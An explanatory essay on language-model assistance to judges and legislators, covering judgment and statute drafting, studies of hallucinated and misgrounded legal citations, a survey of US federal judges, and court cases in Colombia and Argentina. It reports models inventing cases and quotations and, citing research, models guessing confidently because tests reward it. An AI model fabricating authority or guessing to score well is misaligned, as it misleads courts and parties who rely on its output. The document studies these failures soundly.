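# Language model assistance to judges and legislators and its effects on legal reasoning

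## How judgments and statutes are written, and what a language model adds

Judges, legislators and the people who work for them have begun to use language models to research, summarise and draft legal texts. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to a request, and a chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Below, "binding texts" are judgments, court orders and enacted laws, which people must obey whether or not they agree with them. Several people usually help write a binding text, and each of them checks something. The effect of a language model depends on whose work it does and which checks remain.

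### From the parties' filings to a judgment

A judge learns about a lawsuit largely from documents. Each side files a brief, a written argument that sets out the facts, cites the law and asks for a result. In the United States federal courts, law clerks do much of the work on these documents. They are lawyers whom a judge employs to research cases and prepare drafts. The *Law Clerk Handbook*, published by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training agency, describes their work. The parties nearly always present the facts incompletely or with a slant, so the clerk compares the two versions and checks both against the exhibits and sworn statements. Before a hearing, the clerk may write a bench memo, often a page or two, that summarises the briefs and lists points to raise. For a motion (a request for a ruling on a particular point), the memo may recommend an outcome.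 Some judges also want a draft order, while others do not want their clerks' views on the merits of a case at all.

An opinion explains the court's decision. The clerk studies both sides' arguments and discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge. The clerk then does more research, plans which issues the court must decide, and outlines and drafts the opinion. The finished opinion introduces the parties, tells the facts, states the law, applies it and announces the outcome. The Center recommends that, before the opinion is issued, a clerk who did not work on it check the spelling and page numbers of its citations and confirm that each case supports the point it is cited for. Factual statements are checked against the transcripts and documents, never against the briefs alone.

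Lawyers for the parties sometimes write part of the court's text too. A judge who has ruled aloud may ask the winning side to draft the order, and some judges ask for proposed findings of fact, which they revise before adopting any. A law clerk checks that a proposed order matches the judge's decision and that the losing side's lawyer has approved its form. It is therefore ordinary for a judge to sign words that someone else wrote. The safeguard is that the writer has read the record or has an opponent who will read the draft.

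Once the judge has revised and signed the opinion, the court enters its judgment in the official record. In American usage, the judgment is a short separate document that states who won and what must happen. English lawyers use the word for the whole reasoned ruling, and we use that wider sense here. Courts publish many, but not all, of their rulings. The loser may appeal, and the higher court can affirm the ruling, reverse it, or send the case back with instructions.

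### Precedent and the duty to give reasons

A judgment settles one dispute, but in common-law countries such as the United States and England it can also bind later courts. Under the doctrine of precedent, a court must follow the rules that higher courts in its own system laid down in earlier cases, and it often follows its own. In civil-law countries such as France, judges reason mainly from enacted codes, and earlier rulings carry less formal weight. Common-law lawyers and judges therefore cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. An American lawyer who writes that due process requires proper notice to interested parties will add "*Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950)". The decision is in volume 339 of the Supreme Court's reports, beginning at page 306, and the supporting passage is on page 314, a page number lawyers call the pinpoint.

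Precedent would be of little use if courts announced only results. English courts have also based the duty to give reasons on fairness to the parties. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the plaintiffs appealed because the judge had preferred one side's evidence without explaining why. Lord Justice Henry held, as reported in The Independent, that without reasons a losing party cannot know whether the court misdirected itself, and so whether there are grounds for appeal. He added, in a passage quoted by the Legal Action Group, that having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes it much more likely that the decision rests soundly on the evidence. On this second rationale, the benefit comes from working out the reasons, which makes it directly relevant to machine drafting.

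The duty to give reasons has limits. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal required a judgment to let the appeal court understand why the judge reached the decision. The judge need not mention every factor, and some reasons may be implicit in a finding, according to the case summary *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*. The court applied the duty to a routine procedural decision in *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors* (2025). The judge below had given a brief oral ruling and invited the parties to glean some of the reasoning from the discussion at the hearing. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2025), a bulletin by English barristers, reports that the appeal judges let the order stand but held that the reasoning fell short.

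Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions lack detailed reasons or give none at all. American judges, for example, dispose of some motions with the single word "Granted" or "Denied". Katz and Zamir treat the link between writing and careful thought as an expectation that researchers can test.

### From a proposal to a statute

In the US Congress, anyone may draft a bill, but only a member may introduce it. Members usually turn to legislative counsel, the lawyers a legislature employs to turn policy proposals into statutory language. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) starts with whether a new law is needed, since an existing statute may already do the job. The drafter then has to settle with the member's staff whom the rule applies to, what exceptions it has, which agency will carry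 it out, what happens to someone who breaks it, when it takes effect, and which existing laws it would contradict.

A statute's legal effect often depends on small words. A definition saying that a term "means" A, B and C covers nothing else, while one saying that it "includes" them may also cover D. "Shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives permission, but "may not" is a prohibition. Drafters prefer the singular because "Drivers may not run red lights" leaves room to argue that one driver at one light has broken no rule. A drafter who adds a paragraph to an older statute must write it as though it were already there, because "this Act" in the new paragraph refers to the older statute, not the bill. All the older statute's general definitions also apply to the new paragraph. A sentence that reads well and looks correct on its own can therefore have the wrong legal effect once it is inserted.

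After a bill is introduced, a committee may examine and amend it in a session that Congress calls a markup, and members may amend it again on the floor. If the House and the Senate pass different versions, a conference committee can work out a common text. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts language at each of these stages, so new wording can enter late. Both chambers must pass the same text, which becomes law if the President signs it, if the President does nothing for ten days and Congress is still in session, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The government then prints the law separately as a "slip law", adds it to the chronological *Statutes at Large*, and sorts most of its general and permanent provisions by subject into the United States Code. Other legislatures follow different steps but also enact an exact wording.

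### How a language model produces text

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, describes language models as systems that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word. The model takes the request, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a huge body of writing. A chatbot answering in this way produces a likely continuation of the text, in many cases a true one, without consulting a law library.

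Fabrication is the failure that lawyers know best: the model invents a case, quotation, statute or fact and presents it as real. The usual name for this is hallucination, though many writers, the judiciary among them, use that word for other errors too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to ordinary statistics. Spelling follows patterns, and a model that has read enough text rarely misspells. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only have met it or not. Their argument goes through a simpler task. Suppose that someone uses the model to sort statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Under mild conditions, the model's rate of error when it writes is then at least about twice its rate of error when it sorts:

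error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

When birthdays do not appear in the training text, a model can sort true ones from false ones no better than by tossing a coin, so nearly every such birthday it produces will be wrong. Models do almost as badly on facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This bound does not apply to every model, since one that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would be useless.

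Case citations combine regular and arbitrary facts. A citation gives two names, a volume, an abbreviation, a page and a year, and a model easily reproduces this form. The numbers are arbitrary, because nothing about the law of due process implies that *Mullane* is in volume 339. *Mullane* appears in so many documents that a model will probably cite it correctly. A little-cited trial court ruling may appear once or never, so a model's citation to it may look real but be wrong.

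Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model scores better on average by guessing. They propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for instance, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

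Experiments with legal citations fit this account. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal questions built from American court opinions and asked them, without any search tool, for the cases the court had relied on. None scored above 7 out of 100, and the models that failed nearly always named a specific case instead of admitting doubt. The scoring was harsh, since a real and relevant case earned nothing if the court had not cited it. A more telling result is that instructing the models to admit uncertainty removed some of the confident inventions but did not make the remaining citations correct more often.

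### Tools that look up documents first

Legal publishers now sell tools that search a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares answering without and with such a search to taking a closed-book and an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a chatbot working from memory produces the year its training makes most likely. A retrieval tool first finds the case in the database, then passes what it found to the language model along with the question, and the model writes the answer. Many general chatbots can now search the web in a similar way, so the important distinction is whether the program looked anything up for a particular answer, and where it looked.

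Retrieval makes a language model much less likely to cite a case that does not exist, but the case it cites may still be the wrong one. These systems commonly search for similar text, which is a poor guide to legal authority. Two passages may read almost identically even though one comes from another state or from before a higher court changed the rule. In one test, a LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that was still good law but only described *Casey*. The search will also return documents for a new legal question even if none of them settles it.

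Both steps failed in another example. Magesh and colleagues asked the same tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge, and attributed it to Wilgarten. The tool probably retrieved this case because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the short ruling used the word "judge" nine times, which made the text similar to the query. The tests date from 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool, but the mechanism is general. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that does not support it. They think such answers are potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader who looks up the citation finds that it exists.

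A model may misjudge whether a page supports a claim even when it has the correct text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted some of them, either by substituting another case or by changing only the pinpoint page. The models then read the cited text and judged whether it supported the sentence. They caught nearly every unrelated case but often accepted the wrong page of the right case. Even the strongest settings missed more than a third of these page errors in court opinions, because the models mistook a shared topic for support. Verma does not claim that the altered citations mirror the mistakes models make when drafting, and a few altered pages may have supported the sentence after all. Still, the test isolates the judgment of support, because the models had all the text they needed. Telling them to check the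 page more strictly caught more errors but also led them to reject more good citations.

The Federal Judicial Center assigns this same check to a second law clerk. It is slow, since someone has to open the case, read it and compare. The English guidance accordingly accepts AI tools for reminding judges of material they would recognise as correct, but calls them a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for what goes out in their name.

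### When an error gets through

A lawyer's opponent gains by exposing errors in the lawyer's brief, and the judge and clerks should look up the cases before relying on them. The brief binds no one in the meantime. But the parties ordinarily first see the reasoning in a ruling when the court issues it, and by then it has legal effect unless a court suspends it. A losing party who finds a fabricated case must ask the judge to correct the ruling or pay for an appeal, within a deadline. Until someone objects, other lawyers may cite the ruling as authority. Judges have already had to withdraw rulings over citations and quotations that did not exist.

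An appeal court can read the reasons in a judgment, find one of them false or missing, and ask whether the result still stands, as the Court of Appeal did in *GLAS*. A statute usually contains no reasons to review in this way. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages even a statement of purpose that summarises the bill, because courts may interpret any mismatch between the summary and the operative text in unpredictable ways. Courts can interpret a badly drafted provision, or strike it down if it breaches the constitution, but they cannot set it aside because the drafter reasoned poorly. If a drafting tool writes "means" where the members intended "includes", and both chambers pass the bill, the narrower definition is the law until the legislature amends it.

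## When assistance becomes delegation of the decision

Judges can use a language model for tasks ranging from transcribing a hearing to proposing which side should win. Delegation means handing over the decision itself, rather than getting help with the work that leads to it. The courts discussed below agree that judges may accept help but may not delegate, though they have found the boundary hard to locate. A judgment contains reasons as well as a result, so a model that writes the reasons may take over part of the decision even if the judge chose the winner.

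### From transcription to deciding

One way to look for the boundary is to rank tasks by how much of the judge's work the program does. Transcription takes over the least, because the program turns speech or handwriting into text that anyone can check against the original. In a search, the program finds cases or passages and the judge still reads them, although a precedent that the search misses may never reach the judgment. A summary takes over more, because the program chooses what matters in a document and the judge may never open it.

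How much reasoning a judge delegates by asking a language model for a draft depends on the document. An order rescheduling a hearing needs almost none, but drafting the passage that rejects the defence's arguments involves choosing which arguments to answer and how. A judge can also ask for a second opinion, either arguments or a proposed answer, to compare with his or her own view. How much this delegates depends on whether the judge already has a view. Delegation is greatest when the program picks the outcome and the judge only signs.

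Whether a judge has delegated anything depends on more than the task's place on this scale. A judge who reads only the program's summary of the testimony has let the program determine which testimony counts, while one who asks for a complete draft and checks each sentence against the file may have kept the whole decision.

### What US federal judges report

The most systematic evidence on how judges use AI comes from the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed the 1,738 federal judges they counted as active in August 2025 and randomly selected about 29% of each type (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal). District courts appoint magistrate judges, who handle pretrial work and some whole cases. Of the 502 judges selected, 112 responded between 2 and 19 December 2025. The team knows of no earlier study of federal judges'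 AI use based on a random sample, according to *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, a Northwestern Engineering news release from the researchers' university.

The questionnaire listed twelve tools, from ChatGPT to the AI features of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Of the judges who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of them in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, while 19.6% did so monthly and 19.6% rarely. Judges favoured products built for lawyers. More had used Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) than ChatGPT (28.6%). The questionnaire also asked judges to tick the tasks for which they used AI, and 110 answered.

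| Task | Judges who reported it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, articles and other documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Editing documents not filed in cases | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting filed documents | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Reported use is therefore mostly for searching and reading. Two people reported using AI for making decisions, a phrase the questionnaire did not define, so it could cover ruling on the merits or choosing a hearing date. Even searching and reading carry risks. One judge told the researchers that a colleague had used an AI tool to summarise the facts from a transcript, and the summary included a witness who had never testified.

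Fifty-one percent of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, very infrequent use, or both. They also chose not to define artificial intelligence, so some judges may not have counted a feature inside a research database. One judge asked whether text prediction qualified.

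Judges reported that law clerks and other staff used AI somewhat more than they did themselves, and 39.8% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research. A third of judges permitted AI use (25.9%) or permitted and encouraged it (7.4%), while 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges with different policies still agreed a good deal on which uses to allow. One who encouraged AI use barred it from generating the text of orders and opinions, and one who formally prohibited it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. In many of the written comments, judges allowed AI for research but not for reasoning or drafting.

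A response rate of 22.3% limits what these numbers can show. The researchers chose the 502 judges at random, but the 112 who replied may differ from the rest. Enthusiasts may have been keener to answer, or users may have stayed silent because federal judges had recently had to withdraw rulings that contained AI errors. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points for a question that divides the judges evenly, but it covers only random sampling error, not this possible bias. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used such a tool, the share of users among the 502 would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot establish the true share. Only six appeal judges replied, so the results for them are especially uncertain. The figures for staff are weaker still, since they rest on what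 judges know about other people's habits, and some judges wrote that they did not know.

### Tools that courts run themselves

Some judges in the survey were waiting for their own institution to provide tools. One wrote that the federal judiciary had so far given approved tools only to certain judges or districts in a pilot programme, and that chambers would start using them once they had access and training.

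Courts in the Argentine province of Río Negro have gone much further. Their IT department built a program for suits in which the province or a municipality seeks unpaid tax. It checks the defendant's details, the amount claimed and whether inheritance or bankruptcy proceedings are under way, then prepares a judgment for signature. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the program helped to prepare 3,461 (79%) of the 4,373 rulings that the province's administrative courts issued in the first half of 2026, up from 56% a year earlier. Processing a file took about an hour by hand and now takes about three minutes. The average suit now takes less than three working days, down from 6.5 days.

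Officially a judge still decides every case, but the program does both the checking and the drafting, so the judge's contribution depends on how closely he or she reads the result. This is easier to defend in simple cases. Most of the rulings were payment orders, which a court issues on the creditor's documents and the debtor can then contest, and they depend on a few facts that a clerk could look up. BarilocheOpina gives no figure for how often judges refuse to sign. Even a refusal rate close to zero could mean either that the drafts are accurate or that nobody reads them. The article also calls the program artificial intelligence without saying whether it contains a language model, and fixed rules could perform all the checks the article lists. Río Negro is therefore better evidence about judges signing prepared judgments in bulk than about language models.

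### Colombia: a chatbot consulted after the decision

The leading ruling on a judge's open use of a chatbot is *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), by Colombia's Constitutional Court. The case began when a mother living in extreme poverty asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for transport to it. By her account, the insurer never processed the exemption or answered the transport request. She then brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The insurer argued that autism was not in itself a mental disability that qualified for an exemption. A municipal judge ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

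The circuit judge who heard the appeal, Juan Manuel Padilla, upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. He found that the fees kept the child from treatment and that the insurer had not shown that the mother could pay them. He then said he would use artificial intelligence to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and copied four questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers into the judgment. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from these fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

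ChatGPT answered yes to the first question and attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015. The Constitutional Court later based the same exemption on two other statutes and a decree. On the second question, it wrote that a judge would probably grant the claim if the fees were affecting the child's health, but that the outcome depended on the facts. Its answer about the Court's case law was favourable but named no case. Padilla explained in the judgment that he wanted to save drafting time, after checking the information, and not to replace the judge's decision. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* quotes him making the same point in a radio interview.

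The Constitutional Court did not take the case at first, but did so after two of its justices and the national ombudsman's office pointed to the lack of rules on judges' use of such tools. It questioned Padilla, consulted universities, civil society groups and OpenAI, and had one of its offices put his questions to ChatGPT for comparison. The Court was concerned about whether a judge or a program had issued the decision, and whether the reasons were real or the product of invention and bias.

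On 2 August 2024 the Court held that Padilla had not violated the right to due process, chiefly because he had turned to ChatGPT only after stating his position, identifying the constitutional provisions and an earlier case with matching facts, and applying them to the child. The program had therefore not replaced him. The Court nonetheless found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, though he had met the privacy requirement because he had entered no personal data about the child or the parties. The Court partly upheld his judgment, widened the child's right to transport, and told judges to follow twelve principles when they use such tools, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting the tool for human reasoning. It also gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue a guide.

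The Court's test rightly looks at what the judge did instead of the label on the task. Asking a chatbot whether a claim should succeed belongs near the top of the scale, yet the Court accepted it because the answer came too late to influence the result. That timing is hard to prove, because judges choose the order in which a judgment presents its steps, and it need not match the order in which they thought. The Court also had Padilla's own statement that he had decided first, but a judge who consulted a chatbot before deciding could write an identical text. The test also allows a use that contributes very little. If Padilla's reasons were complete before he opened ChatGPT, the four answers added only length. A judge who wants to save a lot of time will ask the chatbot to supply the reasons.

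A Colombian trial for sexual offences shows the opposite order. Before closing arguments, defence lawyers found a draft judgment in the electronic case file that assessed the evidence, convicted their client and imposed 18 years in prison. The draft showed signs of AI use. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the country's Supreme Court held that the draft compromised the judge's impartiality and made the last stage of the trial meaningless. A draft written without AI would have had the same fault.

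### Esquel: a leftover phrase

In the second major case, the judge did not disclose using a language model. *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), by the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the criminal appeal chamber of a town in Argentine Patagonia, concerned a November 2023 break-in in which someone broke a window of a flat and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. In June 2025 a judge sitting alone convicted a man of simple robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

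Two pieces of evidence were central. A police officer had recognised the man in footage from security cameras near the flat, and a forensic expert had compared the images with photographs of him, his clothes and his car. The defence objected that it had never seen formal records of how the police copied the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the examination date given to the parties. The trial judge rejected both objections in section IV of his judgment, saying that the defence had not shown how either had harmed it.

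Just above that section, the appeal judges found a line in Spanish that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The defence had not mentioned it. The judgment did not disclose any use of AI, although the province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had adopted its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) two months before the conviction. These rules allow judges to use generative AI for drafting, but require human review and forbid delegating decisions.

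The three appeal judges unanimously annulled the conviction on 15 October 2025 but disagreed on how much the line proved. Judge Carina Estefanía thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. At a minimum, she wrote, he had failed to supervise the tool, since he signed a judgment that still contained part of its reply. She also noticed that section IV ended by declaring the evidence valid for an assessment "in the following pages", although the trial judge described that assessment as already done. He seemed to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could admit it.

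Judge Martín Zacchino considered whether a subordinate or a chatbot had written the passage. He thought a subordinate's authorship would be more serious, but the trial judge had no such staff, and the neutral Spanish of the phrase pointed to a chatbot. The phrase alone did not justify annulment, because the rules allow judges to use a chatbot. Annulment was justified because nobody could tell whether the judge had used the program to tidy his own text or to devise the legal solution. The words "without citations" added to the problem, because a reader could no longer trace the sources. Zacchino also found that Section IV wrongly described video evidence as "presented and reproduced", when nobody had played the video at the trial.

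Judge Hernán Dal Verme was the most explicit about the uncertainty. He wrote that the instruction might have been meant to improve the prose or might have been delegation, and he left the question of whether it broke the ban on delegation to the high court's disciplinary powers. But he gave reasons of unknown origin no more weight than bare assertion, and held that a convicted person must be able to challenge the reasons for the conviction. Dal Verme checked whether the trial judge had explained his reasoning when he announced the verdict, which might have repaired the defect. In the recording, the judge said only that he had dealt with the two objections and found the evidence valid.

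The Esquel judge had announced his result, including the rejection of the objections, before he issued the written judgment, so he would probably have passed a test of only whether a human had chosen the outcome first. But unlike Padilla in the Colombian case, who had given his own reasons before he consulted ChatGPT, the Esquel judge gave his reasons for rejecting the objections only in the section that carried the chatbot's phrase.

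The chamber ordered a new trial before another judge, ruled out a heavier sentence, and referred the trial judge's conduct to the high court. Prosecutors then took the case to the high court, which revoked the annulment and sent the case back for a differently composed chamber to decide the defence's original objections (Poder Judicial del Chubut, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A. s/ recurso de queja*). The Esquel ruling is therefore not a precedent for annulling judgments made with a chatbot's help, but its opinions are still worth studying because they set out the argument against delegation at length.

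### The argument against delegation

The argument starts from what Latin American lawyers call the right to the *juez natural*, the judge whom the law assigned before the case arose. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel finds this right in the Argentine constitution and the American Convention on Human Rights. Its classic purpose is to stop a government from creating a special court, or moving a case to a friendlier one, after the event. Estefanía extended the right, writing that it implies the decision must come from a person the state has appointed to make it. Dal Verme added that if the law forbids trial by the wrong judge, it must even more strongly forbid a decision by technology that private companies developed and the parties cannot control.

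That extension is open to dispute, because nobody moved the Esquel case to another court and the assigned judge signed the judgment. Estefanía's argument that delegation could abolish the limits on a judge's jurisdiction, because programs have no territorial bounds, is also weak, since textbooks have none either. A better argument is that parties with an assigned judge know who the judge is and can object if he or she is biased or has dealt with them before. In this case the defence had asked two of the appeal judges to consider stepping aside because they had been involved in earlier prosecutions of the same man. Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had information about the man's previous convictions, and whether this had influenced its assessment of the evidence. No one could answer, because no one had seen what the trial judge typed in.

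Another argument is that deciding a case includes weighing the evidence and forming reasons as well as announcing who wins. The constitution of Chubut requires judges to give logical and legal reasons, and its code of criminal procedure does not allow a list of documents or a dogmatic assertion to replace them. Estefanía quoted the American judge Jerome Frank, who thought a judge's most important work was choosing the premises. Once someone has settled which facts count and which rule applies, little remains to be done. Zacchino argued that the duty to state reasons influences the decision from the start, since a judge who must justify a result has to think more critically while reaching it. This is close to the English view that having to give reasons concentrates the mind.

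The right to an assigned judge concerns who decides, so a valid argument that the judge never considered does not satisfy it. One could reply that only the published reasons matter, because judges may well reach a view first and work out the justification later, and an appeal court can review only what they wrote down. Zacchino's definition supports this reply. He held that reasoning that stays in the judge's head does not count, however good it is, and by the same logic reasons on the page should count wherever they came from. Section IV did contain reasons, and the appeal judges could have asked whether they were sound. They declined because the accused would then have received an answer to his objections for the first time on appeal, with no further review as of right. The reply does show that the origin and quality of reasons are separate questions, since a chatbot can supply a valid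 argument and a judge can supply a bad one.

The last step is the claim that a judge who signs a generated text neither weighs evidence nor forms reasons. This is true of a judge who signs without reading, as seems to have happened with the Esquel judgment, which contained a stray line and referred to a video that nobody had played. But a judge may instead read the draft with the file open, strike out what the evidence does not support and adopt the rest for reasons he or she could defend. That judge has weighed the evidence, although starting from someone else's words may pull the result towards the draft. The argument is therefore an objection to adopting text from any source without examining it, but not to every generated sentence in a judgment.

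The text of a ruling may not show whether a judge adopted a model's output carefully or carelessly. This is why the Esquel judges put so much weight on disclosure of the tool, the instructions and the data entered. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court could examine Padilla's use because he had printed his questions and the answers. But annulling a judgment over a leftover line penalises judges who hide their use badly. Estefanía acknowledged that without that line the chamber would never have discovered the model's use. Courts' rules differ on whether judges must disclose that they used a model.

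### Clerks also write drafts

Judges signed drafts written by law clerks and the winning side's lawyers long before chatbots existed. If a judge who revises and signs a clerk's draft has still decided the case, a judge who revises and signs a chatbot's draft seems to have decided it too. This is a serious objection to the argument above, which concerns what the judge does, because the judge seems to do the same thing in both cases.

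One reply to the comparison with clerks is that the ban on delegation covers staff too. Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a judge who hands judicial functions to subordinates makes the resulting acts invalid and risks removal for misconduct. Zacchino accordingly thought a ghost-written section would have been worse than one written by a chatbot. Clerk drafting is acceptable when the judge has already decided and the clerk writes up the decision, which is roughly the sequence in the Federal Judicial Center's handbook. The Colombian court approved the same sequence for a chatbot. On this view, the clerk comparison does not excuse a judge who pastes in a chatbot's reasons, because a judge who signed a clerk's reasons unread would not be excused either.

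Some judges, though, sign clerks' drafts after light revision, and critics of chatbots need to explain why the machine is worse in those cases. They usually point to accountability. A clerk is a lawyer with professional duties and a career to protect, and one judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey treats citing invented cases as grounds for dismissal, while a program faces no such consequences. But the parties never held the clerk responsible, since the judge answers to them for the whole text. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs a generated judgment or the program's maker is responsible for its errors. The English guidance leaves responsibility with the judge. Holding the maker responsible instead would leave the losing party pursuing a software company over a court's mistake. If the judge answers for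 everything in both cases, a clerk's fear of dismissal matters mainly because it makes the draft more careful.

Knowledge of the file is a stronger ground for distinguishing clerks from chatbots. A good clerk has studied the record, so the judge can rely on the draft to reflect it. A chatbot has only what someone typed in or uploaded and general patterns from its training. As an informal test, a clerk in the survey finished a memo for her judge and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. The judge did not know which tool she had used, and one that searches a legal database would probably have invented fewer. Better tools can also reduce the clerk's advantage. If a program had the full record and linked every factual statement to a page, the judge could rely on its draft to reflect the record, provided that someone checked the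 links.

Clerks also differ from chatbots in that they can explain how they wrote a draft. If a judge asks why the draft relies on one witness and ignores another, a clerk can describe what he or she read and thought, and the judge can test the answer. A chatbot will also answer, but it generates the answer as it generated the draft, by predicting likely text, so the answer may not describe how it produced the draft. It is therefore more important that generated drafts give reasons anyone can check against sources, which is why the missing citations troubled the Esquel judges so much. The difference is a matter of degree, since clerks forget and rationalise, and judges do not always ask. One judge in the survey worried about missing a nuance when editing the work of human staff, and thought AI multiplied that risk.

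Better tools could weaken the arguments about the file and about checking, so those arguments justify caution with current drafts but not a permanent ban. The right to an assigned judge applies however good the draft is, and it rules out decisions by clerks and programs alike.

The comparison also assumes that the clerk wrote the draft. Judges in the survey reported that their staff used AI more than they did, about a quarter had no official policy, and some did not know what their staff did. A judge who does not know can sign generated reasons believing that a lawyer who had read the record wrote them. In Esquel, Zacchino could rule out a subordinate because the trial judge had none. If an appeal court found the same line in a judgment from a chamber with clerks, it would also have to ask who had pasted it in and whether the judge knew.

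## Invented cases and quotations in court rulings

The Esquel judges annulled a conviction because they could not tell who had written the reasons for it. Other courts have issued rulings that cite decisions, quotations or facts that do not exist. The problem appeared first in lawyers' briefs. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such incidents, records ten invented decisions in that case.

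### Four kinds of false statement

An invented case is a citation to a decision that no court issued. A false quotation attributes words to a real decision or statute that does not contain them. A ruling may also misdescribe a real case, such as by saying that the plaintiff won when the plaintiff lost. It may also invent facts, such as a party who never joined the suit or a witness who never testified. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer and data scientist who keeps the database, labels false case law as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and he often gives one filing several labels. In *Mata* he also recorded a false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. According to Morgan Lewis' *The risks of hallucinations and misuse of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), French courts have met a similar range of errors, including citations to real decisions that do not fit the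 argument.

A citation checker looks up each citation in a legal database. It catches invented cases well, because the lookup finds nothing or finds a different case at that volume and page. It misses false quotations from real cases, because the citations are correct. To catch those, the program must also search the full text of the decision for the quoted words, allowing for the cuts and bracketed changes that lawyers legitimately make. People miss false quotations too. Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations* reports that Michael Yadegari, the opposing lawyer in a California appeal, admitted that bogus quotations from real cases had fooled him. He had been too busy writing his own briefs to check. Because he had not caught them, the court declined to make the other lawyer pay him anything.

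A misdescribed case is even harder to catch, because someone has to judge whether the decision supports the claim, and language models often got that wrong in Verma's tests. A citation checker cannot catch invented facts, because no law database records who the plaintiffs are in a pending suit or what a witness said under oath. A ruling that names the wrong parties can therefore pass a citation check. Such facts have to be checked against the case file.

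### New Jersey: an intern's research

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Xavier Neals, of the federal trial court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a class action by shareholders who accused directors and officers of the drug company CorMedix of misleading investors. On 22 July the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to the court to point out errors in the opinion, but he did not ask the judge to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

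Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later summarised Lichtman's complaints in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). According to the letter, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, and attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. It also reported that judges in earlier cases had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted.

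A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls the made-up citations in this opinion and in the Mississippi order discussed below "obvious hallucinations". Grassley's summary of the errors in the New Jersey opinion lists no invented case, though, and the opinion stood for three weeks before anyone told the court. A checker that only tested whether the cited cases exist would probably have passed it. The statements falsely attributed to the defendants were perhaps the most serious error, since the suit was about what they had told investors.

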